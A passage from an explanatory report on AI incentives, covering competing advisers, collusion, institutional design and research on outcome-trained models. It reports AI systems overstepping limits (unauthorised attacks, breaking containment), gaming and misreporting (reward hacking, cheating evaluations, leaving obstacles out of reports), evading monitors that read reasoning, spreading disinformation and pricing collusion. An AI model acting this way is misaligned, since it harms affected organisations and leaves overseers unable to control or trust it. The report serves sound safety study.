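| Type 1, drug A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Type 1, drug B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Type 2, drug A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Type 2, drug B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Each adviser always prefers its own drug, but the average of their payoffs is exactly the benefit to the patient, because their biases cancel out. Collina and colleagues call this market alignment. In general, it requires weights w_i that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

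$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \eta$$

for every action a and every state of the world y. Here u is the user's payoff, U_i is adviser i's payoff, and η is the largest remaining gap. In the table, both weights are one half, and c and η are zero.

The advisers first commit to how they will answer questions, much as a company fixes a model before releasing it. The user then questions them and decides what to do. A second condition is that if one adviser switches to the answers a perfectly aligned adviser would give, the user's decisions must be the same whichever adviser switches. This holds if those answers let her work out her best action, for example because each adviser can reveal everything it knows. The model assumes that all the advisers have the same information.

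Under these conditions, the user's average payoff in any Nash equilibrium is at least

$$V^* - 2\eta$$

where V* is what she would get with a perfectly aligned adviser. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and η is 0.05, she loses at most 0.1.

The proof depends on what each adviser could gain by becoming honest. Suppose neither drug adviser reveals the patient's type and the doctor prescribes drug A to everyone. Patients get an average benefit of 0.55, compared with 0.6 under honest advice. Adviser A gets 0.85 and adviser B gets 0.25. If B revealed the patient's type, the doctor would choose the better drug each time and B would get 0.6, so it can't be an equilibrium for both advisers to withhold the type. In general, advice that harms the user by more than 2η lowers the advisers' weighted average payoff, so at least one of them would gain by becoming honest.

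Collina and colleagues also consider a user who tests all the advisers and then uses only the best one. In this case, the same bound holds without the second condition, because she will choose whichever adviser offers the best possible advice.

### Why the advisers have to respond to one another

Consulting advisers with opposite biases isn't enough. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who gets a payoff of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, when two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor always gains from a conviction and the defence lawyer from an acquittal, but each gains more when the verdict is right, and their payoffs add up to the judge's.

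Suppose each lawyer acts as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, since a judge with no other information would convict everyone. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, and half the guilty ones too, which is just few enough that the judge still acquits them all. A third of the verdicts are then wrong and the judge averages 5/3, the same as convicting everyone would give. But if the prosecutor notices what the defence is doing, he gains by revealing who is guilty, which raises the judge's average to 2.

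Debate is an older and simpler proposal for competition over advice, in which two AIs argue and a person picks the winner. Each AI is rewarded only for winning, so debate is outcome-only optimisation in a zero-sum game. Its supporters hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. By contrast, the advisers in Collina and colleagues' main model care about what the user does rather than about winning.

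### What if the advisers collude?

The theorem assumes that each adviser is free to depart from the others' plan, and the proof fails if the others can pay or threaten it not to. Suppose the user's payoff is a quarter of adviser A's plus three-quarters of adviser B's. Some deception would raise A's payoff by 0.4 and lower B's by 0.2, which would lower the user's by 0.05. Normally B would expose it. But if A pays B 0.3, both advisers gain 0.1 and B has no reason to expose the deception. Equal weights would rule out this bargain when η is zero, because any deception that harmed the user would also lower the advisers' total payoff.

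Even with equal weights, advisers that meet repeatedly could keep each other quiet by threatening retaliation, just as retaliation keeps fishing fleets to a quota. Advisers that collude completely are in effect a single adviser. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) studies how much a user can still learn from one misaligned adviser, in a restricted model where the user has to guess a string of bits.

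Advisers can also fail the user without colluding. If every adviser gains an extra 0.2 whenever the doctor books another AI consultation, no set of weights cancels that shared bias, and adding advisers helps only if their biases differ. The constant c can halve the error, leaving η at 0.1, so the theorem guarantees only that the doctor loses no more than 0.2.

### How realistic is market alignment?

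Market alignment is likely if there are enough advisers and their errors are independent and average out to zero. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many advisers are enough. With ten actions, ten possible states and a target of η = 0.1, the formula gives 415 advisers for a 95% chance of success. Fewer may be enough, especially if the weights can differ. But independence is a strong assumption when AI companies train their models on similar text.

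The researchers also tested the condition using language models. They had GPT-4.1 mini judge 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated its answers as the user's values. They created 100 "advisers" by rewording the model's instructions. The best weighted combination of advisers had about 52% less error than the best single adviser. When the target was real people's average film ratings, the reduction was 71–75%. Simply averaging the advisers did poorly, and for films it did worse than the best single adviser.

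These results suggest that a good combination can exist even when no single adviser is well aligned. But the advisers were versions of one model, not products of rival companies. When nine language models were compared with individual people's answers to opinion polls, weighted combinations again came closer to a person's answers than any single model did.

They also calculated the equilibria of small games with up to six advisers. The user never did worse than the bound, and adding a second adviser usually helped her noticeably. The calculations assume ideal players, so they don't show whether trained AI systems would reach such an equilibrium. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that finding one can be computationally hard and that the user has to draw the right conclusions from what the advisers tell her.

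### Institutions for groups of AIs

Instead of relying on a market to produce good incentives, designers could set the rules themselves. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "governance graph", which specifies who may do what, what monitors can see, which actions are penalised or rewarded, and how to record and review evidence. The graph is meant to make following the rules each agent's best response, so that agents that behave well individually don't collude as a group.

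A companion paper by the group applies the framework to AI agents in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 120 minus their total output. At the Nash equilibrium, each makes 40 units, the price is 40 and each earns 1,600. If they collude and make 30 units each, the price rises to 60 and each earns 1,800.

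To deter collusion, the expected fine has to outweigh the extra 200 a firm earns from it each round. If monitors catch collusion 10% of the time, the fine must be above 2,000. If they also wrongly fine honest firms 5% of the time, colluding raises the chance of a fine by only 5 percentage points, so the fine must be above 4,000. Honest firms then lose more than 200 a round on average, so improving the monitoring helps more than raising the fine.

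A fine also has to take away something the agent cares about. Pierucci and colleagues warn that training can give an AI a different goal from the one its designers intended. They cite agents trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and still ran to the end, so a fine paid in coins would not have deterred them. Limiting an agent's access to computers or tools might work better, because those are useful for almost any goal.

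In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues rely more on imposed constraints, proposing that capable systems be built from many specialised agents, each with limited abilities and permissions. For example, no single office assistant should be able to read private data, read untrusted web pages and also send messages outside the company, because a malicious page could then trick it into leaking the data. The agent that coordinates the others also needs limits, or it becomes the all-powerful system the design is meant to avoid.

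Hyland and colleagues suggest adding voting, auctions and reputation systems, but note that these can fail if agents collude, win over the regulator, or pose as many separate agents to gain extra votes. Their position paper argues for a programme of research and does not establish that such institutions would work.

A good test of any of these institutions would let the agents keep learning after the rules took effect, since they might find ways to avoid detection that they had no reason to look for before. It would also measure the harm directly, for instance by tracking the price buyers pay, because a fall in recorded violations could mean that the agents had stopped colluding or had learned to hide it.

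## What do outcome-trained systems do with constraints in practice?

Trained systems are not the ideal players that proofs about incentives assume. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, rewarding results made language models more likely to deceive people or exceed their permissions. AI companies also reported several serious cases involving real computer systems. But the rates of such behaviour vary widely between models, and poor scoring or weak safeguards often contributed, so it is hard to say how much outcome-only optimisation itself is responsible.

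### A reward is not the same as an aim

Game theory takes a player's payoffs as given. Training only makes behaviour that scored well more likely, and it leaves open which rule the trained system is following. Suppose a program learns to run a fishing boat in simulated seasons. It earns money for its catch, but an inspector at the harbour fines it heavily for landing more than the quota. It soon stops landing too much, and it could have learned any of these rules:

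| Learned rule | When a ship offers to buy fish at sea | When the inspector is away |
|---|---|---|
| Catch no more than the quota | Keeps the quota | Keeps the quota |
| Land no more than the quota | Breaks the quota | Keeps the quota |
| Earn as much as possible after fines | Breaks the quota | Breaks the quota |

All three rules earned the same reward in training, because no ship came and the inspector was never away. The last rule matches the reward most closely and is the least safe. A program that learned the first rule has internalised a constraint, though the reward didn't require one. A gap between the reward and the program's aim can therefore help people as well as harm them.

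*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that training never makes a system match its objective exactly. The network may be unable to represent the ideal behaviour, its training data are only a sample of the situations it will meet, and training stops before it finds the best settings. The objective is also an imperfect copy of what the developers wanted. Maier and colleagues conclude that enough optimisation will turn a system against its developers' intentions, and they expect it to resist control because limits rule out some high-scoring behaviour.

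The first part of this argument, that training falls short of its objective, is hard to dispute but establishes very little, since one misclassified photograph is enough to prove it. The conclusion follows only if the errors become disastrous as optimisation gets stronger. Maier and colleagues argue that this is plausibly the normal case, but they do not prove it for real systems.

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, have found a way to measure reward-seeking, a learned aim of doing what the model believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever assigns the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked a model for a random odd number. A stray piece of text suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered "4".

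To measure this tendency, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained them on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a certain coding style while the company's leaders prefer the opposite style. The other copy read the reverse. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where each rate is how often a copy uses style f, G is what it has read about the grader and D is what it has read about the leaders. If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Setting the grader against the leaders matters because a model that reads only about the grader might adopt the style in the belief that everyone likes it.

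Højmark and colleagues applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as the run went on, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed the tool to finish its task. The model's belief about whether the grader rewarded honesty had a large effect on whether the late version kept its promise, and a much smaller effect on the early version.

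This is some of the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can change what a model responds to. But it comes from one training run, with no comparison run that used a stricter grader.

### How training comes to reward cheating

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, suppose a model has to write a program that sorts any list of numbers, and the grader tries the program on three lists. The model could write a program that recognises those three lists and prints stored answers. That program would get full marks but be useless for any other list.

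Hard problems make training more likely to reinforce cheating. With the training method behind R1-Zero, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. But if one attempt cheats successfully, training strongly favours it over the honest failures. So when a problem is beyond the model's ability, cheating may be the only behaviour training can strengthen. If some honest attempts also succeed, training strengthens each of them as much as the cheat.

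Reward hacking doesn't have to come from reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might have a habit of adding a command that skips difficult tests, without reasoning about the grader. A reward-seeking model could behave perfectly as long as cheating didn't increase its reward. A habit of skipping tests would probably stay within programming, but an aim of pleasing the grader could affect any task that seems to be graded.

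### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 of the company's production environments, all with known loopholes, to imitate a real training run whose developers had not worked hard to prevent cheating. They then tested the model in simulations, some based on security incidents from 2026.

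The model exploited loopholes in its tasks and attacked simulated outside systems, in some cases after describing them as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

When there was no clear grader, or no way for bad behaviour to earn a high reward, the model appeared well behaved. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or earn reward beyond the current task. It behaved like the fishing program that maximises its earnings after fines, keeping to limits only when breaking them wouldn't increase its reward. Ordinary tests of the model's behaviour therefore gave little hint of the problem.

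The comparison is good evidence that this training caused the change. It does not establish that the loopholes were responsible, because the earlier version had also had less reinforcement learning. Training a second copy for just as long on the same tasks, with the loopholes closed, would help separate the two explanations. Qi and colleagues rightly call reward hacking only a plausible risk factor behind the real incidents.

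They also suggest ways to limit the damage, including inoculation prompting. Developers tell a model to misbehave during training, which can make it less likely to misbehave later without being told to. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide bad behaviour until something in the context triggers it.

### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Markets can reward deception even when the software has no faults. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They had instructions to be truthful.

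For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 people with different backgrounds, each of whom chose the message they preferred. In the first method, the model learned to imitate the winning message and the reasoning behind it, and in the second, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages. Products, candidates and stories each had 1,024 examples for training and another 1,024 for testing.

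GPT-4o then checked the new messages for harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages in which it found each problem.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen, first method | Qwen, second method | Llama before | Llama, first method | Llama, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
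| Campaign disinformation | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Posts encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |

The rates rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, although many of the changes are small. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Populist rhetoric isn't necessarily false, so the populism rates may not measure breaches of the instructions. After training, GPT-4o still found no misleading claims in at least 97% of the sales pitches.

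El and Zou describe a trade-off in which models succeed more by behaving worse, but their results show a weaker link than their summary suggests. The summary pairs a 4.9% gain in votes, which came from Llama, with a 22.3% increase in disinformation, which came from Qwen. In sales, Qwen won at most 50.5% of contests against its untrained version, yet its rate of misleading claims went up. Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation.

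Some of the increase may therefore come from retraining a model on its own writing, whatever the audience prefers. El and Zou could check this by choosing the winning messages at random. If misleading claims rose just as much, competition would not be the cause.

The experiment also gave the models no reason to be honest beyond the instruction. The audience saw only the messages, so a customer couldn't check whether a smartwatch case was made of silicone, and there were no refunds or bad reviews. Predicting the audience's thoughts didn't add a reason, because those thoughts came from the same uninformed customers. Real buyers can be just as easy to persuade at first. People preferred the product descriptions Llama wrote after training to those it wrote before in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

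### Agents that keep prices high

Sellers can also harm the public by cooperating with each other. Suppose two shops each pay £10 for a product and sell it to 100 customers, who always choose the cheaper shop. If both charge £20, they share the customers and earn £500 each. A shop that cuts its price to £19 earns £900, but only until the other responds. If a price war then brings both prices down to £11, each shop earns £50. A patient seller may therefore keep its price at £20, for the same reason that a patient fishing fleet keeps to its quota.

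Learning agents can reach this outcome without discussing it. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that programs using Q-learning can learn to charge more than they would under competition. Q-learning estimates the long-run reward from each action in each situation and updates that estimate after every result. These programs did not learn from human text, so their high prices came from outcome-only optimisation.

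Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on language models also quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. One reason was concern about starting a price war. Small, apparently harmless changes to the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices.

Agents can also divide markets between them. In the Cournot example with the price equal to 120 minus total output, suppose there are two firms and two products. If both firms sell both products, each earns 1,600 from each product, or 3,200 in all. If each firm takes one product for itself and makes 60 units, it earns 3,600, and buyers pay 60 instead of 40. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that language models in a Cournot market with several products divided the market this way.

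The experiments with language models are weaker evidence about the effects of outcome training than the Q-learning experiments are. The language models had learned a great deal about business before they set any prices, and they were following written instructions. They may have been repeating what people write about avoiding price wars.

Public-goods games test whether agents will contribute to something that benefits everyone. Suppose four players have 10 coins each and can put any number into a shared pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. If everyone puts in all 10 coins, each gets 16. But each coin returns only 0.4 to the player who contributed it. If one player keeps all 10 coins while the others contribute all of theirs, that player ends up with 22 and the others with 12 each.

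*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, become free-riders in such games. This fits the idea that training on results makes models better at finding the selfish move. But reasoning models differ from other models in several ways. With more room to calculate, a model may work out that a coin returns only 0.4, whatever its training. Testing one model before and after outcome training, with the same room to reason, would help to separate these explanations.

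### What happened in 2026

In June 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's cheating made this almost impossible (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited faults in the test or used a forbidden method.

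| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It trusts none of the three estimates. It also believes the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

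In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of the limits their developers had intended to impose on them in a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the agents as trying to complete the task they had been given.

Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic first thought the models had simply believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded that they had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been reckless about possible harm.

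The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Different kinds of information apparently made the two models stop.

Anthropic also looked for the cause in its training but found no single one. Biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which counts against the idea that outcome rewards steadily increased it. Adding more tasks designed to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning. These findings don't contradict those of Qi and colleagues, who trained their model only on environments with known loopholes and measured different behaviour.

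In September, OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model shortly before its planned release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had not quite met the standard for staying within its authority and reporting what it had done. Digital Trends adds that the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of giving up early. These two findings may be connected, because a model that learns to push past obstacles has to distinguish technical faults from deliberate limits, and a reward for finishing the task doesn't teach it to do that.

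OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had by then ended a pause in training its most capable systems, but only after cutting off their internet access. That constraint was imposed from outside and does not depend on the goals the models have learned. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report as finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at avoiding detection by monitors that read its reasoning.

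### How often do models keep to the limits?

Known incidents are rare relative to the amount of use. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as the four it had identified. But most of those transcripts probably offered no opportunity for a serious breach, so they don't show whether a system would commit one when it could.

Harmful actions are much more common in tests that create an opportunity for them. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better outside a simulation.

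The security company Gray Swan has compared more models. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives these rates of reward hacking across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and controls the conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. All these models probably had substantial reinforcement learning, though the results don't establish this. If they did, the huge differences between them suggest that developers' other choices matter a great deal.

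A low rate doesn't prove that a model has good aims, however. A reward-seeking model that realises it is being tested for honesty has a reason to be honest, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI could also detect something worse. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it.

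Different tests of the same model can also give conflicting results. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and credited changes to its training data and to the grading in reinforcement learning. But when the UK's AI Security Institute put the models in simulated security exercises, Astra completed unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards were switched off for these tests, and that the models may have known they were in a simulation. The count also covers only completed attacks, so part of the difference could be that Astra was better at completing the attacks it started.

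### Is the training to blame, or the scoring?

One interpretation is that outcome training weakens constraints, because it rewards a model for getting around any limit that lowers its score. The growing grader gap in o3 and the change in the model trained by Qi and colleagues support this. Another interpretation is that the models learned what faulty graders rewarded, or broke limits that nobody had stated clearly or enforced. This fits the environments full of loopholes, the customers who couldn't check a claim and the exercises with open internet access.

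The known cases support the second reading better, since nearly all of them involve an obvious fault in the scoring or the safeguards. But Anthropic warns that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, because they can find loopholes their developers missed. If developers can never close every loophole, training on outcomes will keep rewarding some breaches, even if the same training would do no harm with a perfect grader.

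A cleaner experiment would train three copies of one model on the same tasks for the same number of steps. The first would earn rewards from a grader with known loopholes. The second would have a grader that scores any use of those loopholes as a failure. The third would imitate honest solutions and get no reward. The researchers would then give all three copies, and the original model, new tasks in which breaking a clearly stated limit would help.

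If only the first copy broke more limits than the original, faulty scoring would be the likely cause. If the second copy did too, but the third did not, rewarding outcomes might itself be the cause. The researchers would then have to search the second copy's training for cheats that its grader had missed, and run the tests both with and without an obvious grader. They could also use the method of Højmark and colleagues to change what each copy believes the grader rewards, since a copy that had learned to respect the limit should keep to it whatever it believes.
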